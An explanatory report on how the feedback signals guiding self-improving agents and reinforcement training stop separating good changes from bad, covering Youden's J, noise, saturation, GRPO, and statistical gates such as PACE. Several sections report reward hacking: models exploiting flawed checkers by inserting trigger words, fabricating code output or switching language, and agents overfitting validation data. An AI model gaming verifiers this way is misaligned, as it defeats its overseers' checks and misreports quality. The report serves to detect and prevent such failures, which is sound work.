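# Teaching agents to notice when their feedback signal has stopped discriminating

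## How feedback guides an agent, and how it stops separating good changes from bad

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and uses the result of each action to choose the next one. People use some agents to improve software, prompts (the written instructions that steer a model), a model's training or the agent's own code. The agent makes a change, gets a score for the changed version, and keeps the change if the score went up. Because the score replaces human review of each change, this works only as long as better versions get higher scores.

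Feedback can stop separating good changes from bad without causing an error. The tests may become too easy, or the model that grades the work may approve everything it gets. The agent keeps proposing and scoring changes, and the scores in its log often look good. At best this wastes computing time, and at worst the agent adopts harmful changes.

### The improvement loop

A coding agent that repairs bugs might try to improve its own instructions. It has 40 tests, each a small repair job that a program marks as pass or fail. With its current instructions, the incumbent, it passes 20. The agent reads through the failures and writes a new version, the candidate, which adds a line about reproducing a bug before fixing it. With the candidate, it passes 22 of the same 40 tests. The rule that decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent is called the gate. Here it compares the two scores, and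 the candidate becomes the new incumbent because 22 is higher than 20. If the candidate had passed 20 or fewer, the agent would have discarded it. In either case, the agent then starts another round.

*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) writes the same loop in symbols. For a version θ and a test xᵢ, ℓ(θ, xᵢ) is 1 if the version passes and 0 if it fails. The score L(θ) is the average of these values over all n tests. In round t the agent proposes a candidate θ′ₜ to replace the incumbent θₜ₋₁, and a "greedy" gate adopts it exactly when L(θ′ₜ) > L(θₜ₋₁). A gain of one test in 40 is enough. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this rule near-universal among self-improving agents. It found that on a set of 40 school mathematics problems, the gate kept adopting changes that brought no gain on a larger, separate set.

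The feedback signal is whatever scores a change. In the example it is a test suite, but it could also be a learned reward (a model that predicts how highly people would rate the work) or a second language model that reads the work and gives a verdict. Any procedure that returns a verdict or score on a piece of work is called a verifier, and a verifier that is a language model is called a judge.

### Measuring discrimination

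Discrimination is how well a verifier's scores separate good changes from bad ones. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it is described by two numbers. The true-positive rate is the share of good changes that pass, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad changes that pass. Subtracting the second from the first gives Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. At zero, good and bad changes are equally likely to pass, so a verdict carries no information. Below zero, bad changes pass more often than good ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes J as a verifier's "net discriminative power" and shows that its sign decides whether training on the verifier's verdicts improves a model or degrades it.

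Suppose a judge passes 90% of good changes and 80% of bad ones. J is only 0.1, despite the high pass rate for good changes. If the agent proposes 100 changes, of which 20 are good, the judge passes 18 of the good ones and 64 of the bad ones. Judging raises the share of good changes only from 20% to 22%, so the agent would have done almost as well without the judge.

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports a judge like this. A system running on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, checked its own answers to 500 mathematics problems. It approved all 385 right answers and 100 of the 115 wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.13. Its verdicts were still correct 80% of the time because most of the answers were right, and a judge that approved everything would have reached 77%. Unlike J, accuracy depends on the mix of good and bad work.

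Computing J requires some work already known to be good and some known to be bad. In practice, this means keeping an audit set of trusted items outside the loop and using it only to check the loop's decisions. J can also change as the work changes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from one model but only 17% from a stronger one. As an agent improves, its work may move outside the range on which anyone has tested its judge.

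### Five ways to lose it

Noise is the most common reason feedback stops separating good changes from bad. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the usual formula for the standard error of a pass rate p on N tests, √(p(1 − p)/N). It estimates how far the observed rate typically lies from the rate the same version would reach on a very large number of similar tests. For 40 tests and a pass rate of 50%, it is 0.079, or about three tests. The standard error of the difference between two independently scored versions is about √2 times as large, so chance alone could easily produce a rise from 20 to 22 passes.

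If each result is an independent draw and the agent scores both versions afresh, a candidate as good as a 50% incumbent wins the comparison about 46% of the time, and a candidate with a true pass rate of 55% wins about 63% of the time. The gate's J for telling a real five-point gain from no gain is therefore about 0.17. With 500 tests, J rises to about 0.45 because the gate then adopts 94% of the real gains. It still adopts nearly half of the candidates that are no better than the incumbent, because exact ties are rare and the greedy rule requires no margin.

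Running the same tests again with nothing changed also gives different results, and the size of this variation is the noise floor. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve agent set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of 500 real software issues. One set-up solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the issues, depending on the run, and the gap between each set-up's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words, did not help. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 web development tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail across two runs of the same model. At that rate, four or five of the imaginary agent's 40 tests would flip, though flips in opposite directions would partly cancel out in the total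 score.

Noise can vary across the tests in a suite. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent passed 15 of 32 test points every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. Repeated runs of the incumbent therefore provide an error bar and also show which tests could still register an improvement.

Scores near the ceiling cause a different problem because they leave little room for improvement to show. At a pass rate of 95%, or 38 of 40, the standard error falls to 0.034, but a new version can gain at most two tests, which is about one standard error of the difference between versions. At 40 of 40, no improvement can show. The greedy gate rejects good and bad candidates alike, so both of its rates are zero, and so is J. A gate that accepted ties would still reject a version that broke something, but it could not distinguish an improvement from a change that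 does nothing. The formula now gives a standard error of zero, which Bowyer and colleagues call "clearly not right". They recommend the Wilson interval for small test sets, which shows that 40 passes out of 40 are still compatible with a true pass rate of about 91%.

This loss of discrimination is called saturation when scores bunch near the highest attainable level. That level can be below 40, for instance if two of the tests are faulty and no correct repair passes them. The same problem occurs when every candidate scores zero, because a version that gets halfway through each job then looks no better than one that never starts.

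A judge may also return the same verdict for every input. Its true-positive and false-positive rates are then equal (both 100% if it approves everything), so J is zero, however steady and confident the output looks. For this reason, Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measure verifiers by their correlation with a trusted reference. A constant verdict scores zero on that scale, but its accuracy equals the share of cases where that verdict is correct, which can be high. They found a judge of this kind in their own company's platform.

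Incomplete tests can pass wrong work. If a bug appears in ten situations and the tests check only three, a repair that handles just those three passes. This happens even with tests that human developers wrote for real projects, such as those in SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened that benchmark's tests and rejected 19.78% of the patches (proposed code changes) that had previously passed. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate using formal verification, which checks code against a mathematical statement of what it should do. About a quarter of one model's patches that passed every hidden test on the same benchmark were flawed.

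Agents often write their own tests, which can accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests against 82,579 patches of known status. Tests from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches, the highest rate among the twelve set-ups, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones, for a J of about 0.39. Tests from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected slightly fewer incorrect patches but accepted many more correct ones, for a J of about 0.53, so picking the strictest tests would have meant picking less discriminating ones. One generated test for a web server had both faults. It ignored the order of network addresses, which the official tests check, and required an error message for an empty setting, which nobody had asked for. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent wrote a test for a function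 unrelated to the reported bug, and the test passed both before and after the fix.

In the remaining case, optimisation itself makes the score worse at separating good changes from bad. The score is a proxy for the quality that people care about, and it can match that quality closely at the start but less closely later. The imaginary agent might add notes to its instructions about where the bugs in these particular 40 jobs tend to be. Its score would rise, but its work on any other bug would stay the same. Incomplete tests make this possible, but it takes repeated selection for higher scores to bring it about.

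Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from errors that a model can learn to trigger. In the training studies they survey, random errors mostly slow learning. When a model can learn to reproduce work that the verifier wrongly approves, true quality may plateau or collapse while the proxy keeps rising, sometimes even when such errors were rare at first. A good J at the start of a run is therefore weak protection, because the loop searches for cases where the verifier is wrong.

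### What a flat score can mean

Noise and a proxy that no longer tracks the goal tend to push the recorded score up, while saturation and a judge that always gives the same score hold it level. A level score is poor evidence that a loop is finished, though it is the sign that most often makes people ask. Yin and colleagues point out that rejecting a candidate leaves the incumbent's score unchanged, so a flat line doesn't show how good the rejected candidates were. In one of their runs, the score appeared to plateau and then improved further.

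Suppose the imaginary agent has stayed at 38 of 40 for thirty rounds. Perhaps no better set of instructions exists for this model. Perhaps one exists, but the agent can't find it because it keeps proposing variations on the same idea. Or perhaps the agent has already proposed a better version, even several times, and the tests could not show that it was better. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who build coding agents that rewrite themselves, write that the point at which such a system stops improving depends both on how good the system is and on how well its builders measure improvement. The same ambiguity appears when researchers compare finished models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reserves "saturation" for top scores that are both indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. It uses "stagnation" for scores that bunch lower down, which may result from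 the limits of the models, noise or an insensitive test, and adds that the data are seldom good enough to separate the two cleanly.

The rejected candidates' scores can help show whether the tests or the proposals are at fault. If they scored 25 or 30 against the incumbent's 38, the tests are separating versions and the proposals are poor. If they all scored 37 or 38, the cause remains unclear. The agent can also damage a version on purpose and score it again. Wang and Qi recommend a similar check for judges, which is to remove the property the judge is meant to measure and see whether its score changes. If the score doesn't change, the verifier is at fault. If it drops, the verifier may still be unable to detect improvements, since a suite at 40 of 40 can give a broken version a lower score but can't give a better one a higher score.

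The agent then has several options. It can continue, which makes sense while there is room to score higher than the current version on the tests and the proposals still vary. But if the gate is adopting changes because of noise in the scores, continuing can lead to a worse version as well as use computing time. The agent can also stop and return the latest version or an earlier one. If the tests are the likely problem, it can get better feedback by adding tests, using harder ones, repeating runs or changing the judge. Scores from before and after a change of tests aren't comparable, though, and an agent that can change its tests freely could make them easier.

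The agent can also escalate, which means stopping and handing the decision to a person with a report. This suits cases where the agent has no trustworthy way to settle the matter itself. On Wang and Qi's platform, escalation is a formal outcome of the gate, which can admit a change, reject it as worse, or refuse to decide. It refuses when nobody has measured the verifier's strength or when there is no copy of the old version to restore, and it records which of these is missing so that the change does not sit in a queue unexplained.

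## Theory and training experiments on how much discrimination learning needs

Most of the quantitative work on how much a feedback signal has to discriminate comes from model training, where each score, called a reward, changes the model's weights directly, without a gate. A model can learn only from scores that differ, and it learns the right thing only if better work tends to get higher scores. Both conditions also apply to an agent that edits prompts or code.

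### When every attempt gets the same score

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common way to train models on mathematics and code. The model makes several attempts at one problem, often eight, and a verifier scores each of them. GRPO then compares each score rᵢ with the group's mean μ and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

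Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Aᵢ is the attempt's "advantage", and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

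If each attempt at a problem passes independently with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group have the same result is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, this is under 1% when p is 0.5, but it is 43% at 0.9, 66% at 0.95 and 92% at 0.99. The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half, its average pass rate is 50%, but no group contains both passes and failures.

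Groups with identical scores are common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged a run with groups of eight on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and found identical scores in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the share of uninformative groups as a warning sign. This requires no new measurement, because training already computes σ, and the share can rise while the usual accuracy and loss curves look stable. Across 245 runs, the share in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. In the fitted line, a share ten percentage points higher was associated with final accuracy about three points lower. Differences in model size and problem difficulty between runs may account for part of this relationship,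 since a weak model both fails many problems outright and finishes with low accuracy.

The right response to the alarm also depends on whether the groups are all wrong or all right. In one of their set-ups, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all right. Easier problems or partial credit can help when groups are all wrong. When they are all right, the agent needs harder problems, unless the verifier is passing everything, and only checking some passing work against a trusted reference can rule that out. An agent that edits its own instructions could compute a similar figure by counting the tests on which its last eight versions all got the same result.

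### Restoring contrast, and what it costs

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a remedy called dynamic sampling, which draws extra problems and discards every group of answers that is all right or all wrong, continuing until the batch is full. When its developers added this to a version that already had their other improvements, accuracy on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%.

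Dynamic sampling must generate more groups as the model gets better. If every problem has a pass rate of 95%, it must generate about three groups of eight attempts for each one it keeps, and at 99% it must generate about 13. *DAPO* argues that the extra generation need not slow training, because a few very long answers often determine how long a batch takes. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), which trains robot-control models, found instead that generation time rose almost in proportion to the number of attempts. In a comparison by He and colleagues, dynamic sampling used 1.8 times as many attempts as ordinary GRPO and raised accuracy on MATH from 65.0% to 68.3%. Discarding the uninformative groups without replacing them reached 67.1% with no extra attempts. With three runs of each method, the difference between 67.1% and 68.3% is within the noise.

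*Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that dynamic sampling discards a group only after generating all of its attempts. Other methods try to predict which groups will split between success and failure. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) first train a probe model on a small part of the data, then choose problems using their pass rates on both the original model and the probe. They need both rates because two problems with the same pass rate on the original model can diverge during training, so that one becomes useful while the other is solved on every attempt.

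The groups that remain after filtering always have mixed outcomes, so the training batches look healthy even when few problems still discriminate. An agent that filters its tests should therefore record how many it discards.

When every problem in a collection is saturated, there may be no useful ones left to select. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models only on problems that the untrained model had solved eight times out of eight, in *Save Your Saturated Data*. Ordinary GRPO raised the 4B model's average over eight benchmarks from 35.8 to 38.7. When they told the model to write wrong solutions on purpose for two of the eight attempts, the average reached 41.2. They also tried adding imaginary zero scores to each group. This creates variation and gives every real attempt a positive advantage, but it adds no information about which attempt was better. It helped the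 1.7B model a little but left the 4B model below ordinary GRPO, at 32.9 with two zeros and 35.9 with three. A similar method had produced gains of four to six points on less saturated data in work by He and colleagues.

Making the attempts more varied has also given mixed results. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated half of each group by choosing evenly among the likely next words, and reported that a 4B model scored 15.1 points higher on AIME 2025 than with GRPO. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to their fully saturated data, the 4B model finished with a lower score than with ordinary GRPO.

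### Accurate scores that barely differ

Many verifiers score on a continuous scale, so exact ties are rare, but the scores can still be too close together to be of much use. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguish a reward's accuracy from its variance. Accuracy is the share of output pairs that the reward puts in the right order. Variance measures how far apart the scores are for outputs the model is likely to produce, and equals half the average squared difference between two such scores. A judge that gives every good answer 0.501 and every bad one 0.500 orders every good-bad pair correctly but has almost no variance.

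The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. In some constructed cases, training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs incorrectly. The proof of this second result covers only simplified models with a separate adjustable number for each possible output. Experiments on real models of up to 8B parameters showed the same tension between accuracy and variance, and in some of them an imperfect reward with more variance worked better than the true reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ, which enlarges small differences between scores and any noise in them by the same factor.

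Reward variance depends on the model as well as on the reward, because different models produce different outputs. A judge that checks only whether code runs can guide a model whose code often crashes, but it stops being useful once the model's code always runs, because every output then gets the same score. An agent that switches to a stronger underlying model may therefore need new tests.

### Why random errors scale the signal by J

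Scores can also differ between equally correct attempts. If all eight attempts are correct and the verifier rejects 10% of correct work at random, the group will have mixed scores 57% of the time. Dynamic sampling would keep such a group, though it contains nothing to learn.

Youden's J measures how much of the signal survives such errors. Write TPR for the verifier's true-positive rate and FPR for its false-positive rate. If a share s of a version's work is good, the share that passes is

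q = TPR · s + FPR · (1 − s) = FPR + J · s

In a comparison of two versions, FPR cancels out. A true difference of d between them becomes an observed difference of J · d.

Chance variation does not shrink along with it. With n independent checks of each version, the standard error of the observed difference is about √(2q(1 − q)/n). For the expected difference to be z standard errors, the comparison needs about

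n = 2z² · q(1 − q) / (J² · d²)

checks of each version, so the number grows roughly as 1/J². To make a rise from 50% to 55% good work stand out by two standard errors, a perfect verifier needs about 800 checks per version. A verifier that passes 75% of good work and 25% of bad work has a J of 0.5 and needs about 3,200. The judge from the earlier example, with a J of 0.1 and pass rates of 90% and 80%, needs about 40,000. That is 50 times as many as the perfect verifier needs, not 100, because pass rates near 85% vary less than pass rates near 50%.

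The same cancellation happens in GRPO, where subtracting the group's mean removes FPR. Rad and colleagues show that the average gap in advantage between good and bad attempts is J/σ. They derive an equation for how the probability b of producing a bad solution changes during training. In its simplest form, with η for the learning rate, it is

db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²

Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J sets the direction of change. Bad solutions become rarer when J is above zero, stay as common as they were when it is zero, and take over when it is below zero. Rad and colleagues call this change in behavior a phase transition. b also stops changing when it reaches 1, because a model that never succeeds produces no successes for training to reinforce.

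To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small and now old model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Bad solutions passed | Good solutions rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
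| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The two rows at 0.3 suggest that passing bad work does somewhat more harm than rejecting good work, a difference that J alone does not show.

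In the theory, random errors with a positive J only delay learning, and halving J doubles the number of training steps. This is milder than the 1/J² above because chance variation averages out over many small updates in the analysis, whereas a gate has to get a single decision right. The experiments stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to show whether the noisier runs would have caught up. Gupta and Joshi find in their survey that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when the training method keeps the model close to its starting point.

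They also report that models differ in how much noise they tolerate. One Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, where J was still 0.4. Even at J = 0, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on the same test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the model had seen the test problems before. A rising benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the reward was informative.

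### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A random error depends only on whether the work is good or bad, while a systematic error also depends on some other property, such as the work's format or a particular word. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, started with a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers and added one flaw at a time. With random errors, training was slower but ended at a similar level, as the theory predicts.

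Systematic false positives had very different effects. One flawed checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another did the same for "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker, compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker. With the "Certainly" checker, the model put the word before otherwise normal reasoning. With the "python" checker, it wrote Python code it couldn't run and made up the output.

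The "python" result contradicts the rule that the sign of J decides the outcome. The flawed checker passed every correct answer, so its true-positive rate was 100% and its J could never fall below zero. The rule therefore predicts stagnation at worst. But it assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of passing. Here, wrong answers containing the word always passed and those without it never did, so writing "python" was a more reliable way to pass than doing the sum.

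J at the start of training also ranked the flawed checkers in the wrong order. One checker accepted answers within a margin on either side of the truth, and training with it reached a plateau. By about step 50 the checker was passing nearly all wrong answers, so almost every attempt got the same score. When Egashira and colleagues kept only one side of the margin, the false-positive rate fell, which raised J, but the results were worse, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low. Conversely, a checker that rejected correct answers in English had a J near zero at first, yet the models still learned after a delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and another model, OLMo, inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector.

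Using a perfect checker on one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

### A leaky test suite, and what an average J hides

The flaws in those experiments were artificial. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the flaws in a test suite that people actually use, the one for MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained small models on the same 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and the extra tests in the other. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

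Training on the original tests barely reduced overall performance. After 400 steps, it made the main 1.5B-parameter model 0.20 percentage points worse on unseen tasks. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. The original tests also raised the training reward by 8.37 points, without any measured gain in ability.

The reward was much less reliable on some tasks. Before training, Zhang had marked 77 tasks as leaky because some sampled solutions passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On those tasks, 45.9% of the solutions rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Some of the extra tests were themselves faulty, so Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded solutions that failed them and judged about 48% to be wrong. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every passing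 attempt failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to apparently wrong code.

The models do not seem to have learned to exploit the gaps. The share of false positives was at its long-run level from the start, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. The share did not grow in 800-step runs with two other models either, though only one of the two was sensitive enough to provide strong evidence. The theory behind J predicts that wrong solutions will gradually disappear when J is positive, yet the false-positive share stayed flat in two of the three models. These results come from models with 1B to 1.5B parameters on short tasks, and a more capable model might find more to exploit. It is also unclear whether training on leaky tests harms performance on similar unseen tasks, because an exploratory comparison gave opposite results for two models.

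An average J can hide this unevenness. Suppose a verifier is perfect on three quarters of an agent's tasks and passes everything on the rest. If both kinds of task have the same mix of good and bad work, its overall J is 0.75, which seems high. But the verifier gives no information on the remaining quarter, and rerunning it does not help, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. The 1/J² estimate holds only when errors are independent from one check to the next.

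Measuring J separately for different tasks and at different times would expose more of these problems. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Zhang's check before training needed only 16 sampled solutions per task, and its ranking of tasks by leakiness had a correlation of 0.80 with where the false positives later appeared. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would have removed about half of the false positives, although for some of those tasks the extra tests were at fault.

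## Sequential tests for keeping or rejecting one change

In a long run, an agent may apply the greedy gate hundreds of times to the same few tests. ZayxShawn compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps the ones that look significant. A statistical gate adopts a candidate only when chance alone would rarely produce the evidence for it.

### How a loop selects for luck

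Suppose the imaginary agent proposes 30 candidates, none better than the incumbent. If each has a 46% chance of winning on 40 freshly scored tests, the greedy gate adopts about 14 of them. Even a gate that adopts a useless candidate only 5% of the time has a 79% chance of adopting at least one of the 30, assuming the comparisons are independent.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes two more sources of false adoptions. An agent that picks the best of several candidates in each round favors the one with the luckiest score. An agent that reuses its test items writes later candidates in response to earlier results, then scores them on the same items. Standard statistical tests assume that nobody used the test data to choose the candidate, so their error rates no longer hold. Using new test items in every round would remove the reuse problem, but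 errors would still accumulate over many comparisons.

Recent systems still use the greedy rule. *VACE* (2026) alternates between training a model and revising its harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around it. It adopts any revision that scores strictly higher on validation data, and acknowledges reuse of that data and noise as limitations. One adopted revision raised the score on the OfficeQA benchmark from 41.51% to 45.28%. Those percentages are consistent with 22 and 24 correct answers out of 53, which would be a gain of two questions.

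### Betting on the candidate

The statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential testing in the 1940s, partly for wartime quality control. An inspector who always tests a fixed number of items wastes effort when the first few are decisive. But running an ordinary significance test after every item and stopping at the first significant result leads to too many errors. Wald's sequential probability ratio test tracks how many times more likely the results are under one hypothesis than under another. The inspector stops when this ratio crosses an upper or lower limit, both set in advance from the acceptable error rates.

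PACE uses a modern relative of this test called an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid no matter how often anyone checks it or when they stop. The gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same items and discards ties, where both pass or both fail. The remaining items, where only one version passes, are called discordant pairs. Each is a win if the candidate passes and a loss if the incumbent does. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each discordant pair has at most a 50% chance of being a win.

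The gate treats these pairs as a series of bets. It starts with a wealth E of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of its current wealth on each pair being a win:

win: E ← E · (1 + λ)

loss: E ← E · (1 − λ)

Expected wealth stays at 1 when wins and losses are equally likely, because the two factors average 1, and it falls when losses are more likely. Large wealth is therefore evidence that the candidate is better.

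PACE accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated chance of accepting a candidate that is no better. The threshold comes from Ville's inequality (1939). A gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 in a fair or unfavorable game, and can never go into debt, has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. If a gambler who stops at 20 got there more than one time in 20, their average final wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible in such a game. The bound covers the whole sequence of bets, so the gate can check E after every item and stop early. If the items run out before E reaches 1/α, the gate rejects the candidate.

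ZayxShawn uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so a win multiplies wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the threshold is 20. In Wald's terms, the wealth is the likelihood ratio between a candidate that wins 75% of discordant pairs and one that wins 50%. But PACE has no lower limit on wealth, so it never stops early to reject a candidate.

The imaginary agent's rise from 20 to 22 passes would fall far short. The wealth would be 2.25 if the rise came from two wins and no losses, but only 0.71 if it came from six wins and four losses.

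### When no candidate can pass

Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 1.5⁷, or about 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so PACE needs at least eight wins to reach 20. It needs ten wins if there is one loss along the way, and 11 if there are two.

A candidate can win only on an item that the incumbent fails. The gate accepts a candidate only if it has at least k wins, where k is the smallest whole number for which (1 + λ)ᵏ is at least 1/α. If the agent scores each of 40 items once and the incumbent passes 33, a candidate can win at most seven times. That is too few, so the gate must reject every candidate, even one that passes all 40. ZayxShawn does not derive this limit, but it follows from the rule.

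| α | λ | Wins needed with no losses | Highest incumbent score out of 40 that allows acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 6 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 5 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 12 | 28 |

Larger bets help only a little. With λ near 1, each win almost doubles the wealth, so five failing items are enough. But at λ = 0.9, a single loss removes 90% of the wealth and raises the number of wins needed from five to nine. Four failing items are too few for any such test at the 5% level, because a useless candidate would win four fair coin flips in a row 6.25% of the time.

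The agent can therefore check for saturation before proposing a change by counting the items that the incumbent fails, excluding faulty items that no correct work can pass. If the count is below k, no proposal can pass, so the agent needs more tests or harder ones. A count of exactly k is still poor, because the candidate must fix every failing item before it breaks any other.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gate can validly count repeated items as new draws if it freezes the candidate and draws items at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool. However, the result then applies only to performance on that pool. With enough draws from a pool of 40 items, the gate could accept a candidate that fixes one item and changes nothing else, and the test would not show how the candidate performs on items outside the pool.

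### PACE with and without a real gain

ZayxShawn tested the gate with small, now old Qwen2.5 models solving school mathematics problems. In each round, a separate model proposed one edit to their instructions. The gate used 40 problems, and an adoption counted as false if accuracy did not rise on an audit set of 120 others.

In the first experiment, the starting instructions contained a deliberately harmful line, so removing it brought a large, known gain. Over five runs per model, the greedy gate adopted an average of 3.0 to 3.4 edits per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE adopted one edit per run, always the right one. With the 1.5B model, both gates gained 57 percentage points. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy gate 54, but the greedy results varied too much for five runs to establish a difference. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop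 early. A paired test with a fixed number of items matched PACE's accuracy, so the benefit of sequential testing here was that it needed fewer evaluations.

In the second experiment, there was no large gain to find, and random sampling made the models' answers vary. The greedy gate adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, 72% to 100% of them false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE adopted fewer than one edit per run and left accuracy almost unchanged. The edits counted as false include those with no effect, and possibly some with gains too small to detect with 120 problems. PACE's low adoption rate is also hard to interpret, because PACE could not accept any edit whenever the incumbent passed 33 or more of its 40 problems.

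The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so if an agent tests 100 useless candidates at α = 0.05, PACE may accept five of them on average. The guarantee also fails if the agent has fitted the candidate to the test items. For example, if the imaginary agent adds hints about eight failed jobs to its instructions, the new version can win those eight items and reach a wealth of 25.6 without being better at any other repair. ZayxShawn offers no theorem for this kind of reuse and relies on the experiments instead.

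### How much reuse matters

Sun and colleagues propose a gate called REUSE, which limits what the agent can learn from the tests. The agent develops candidates on separate data, and the gate returns only its decision, without scores or failed items. Later candidates can then depend on the test set only through the list of past decisions. There are only so many possible lists, so the gate can divide its error budget among them. With one candidate per round, the budget for a comparison in round t after p acceptances is

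δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p)]

Here C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the previous rounds. With α = 0.05, a candidate in round 30 after three acceptances has a budget of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The candidate would need at least 31 wins without a loss, which makes the method impractical for a suite of 40 items.

Sun and colleagues had a language model propose changes to a program that classified forest types over 200 rounds, using evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. None of the changes that REUSE accepted were false, compared with up to 20.7% for the other gates. REUSE's final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

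Reusing a large test set may do little harm even without such a gate. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine learning models for eight tasks, with validation sets of at least 5,000 items. Agents that saw only whether each model beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. New agents could also largely reproduce the results from 32-token descriptions, which are too short to hold much detail specific to the validation data.

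Agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

The mathematical bound also depends heavily on the size of the test set. With 5,000 items, 50 attempts and seven improvements, the last model's validation accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence. With only 40 items, the bound widens to 53 points. These experiments offer little reassurance about an agent that has a small test suite and also reads its failures.

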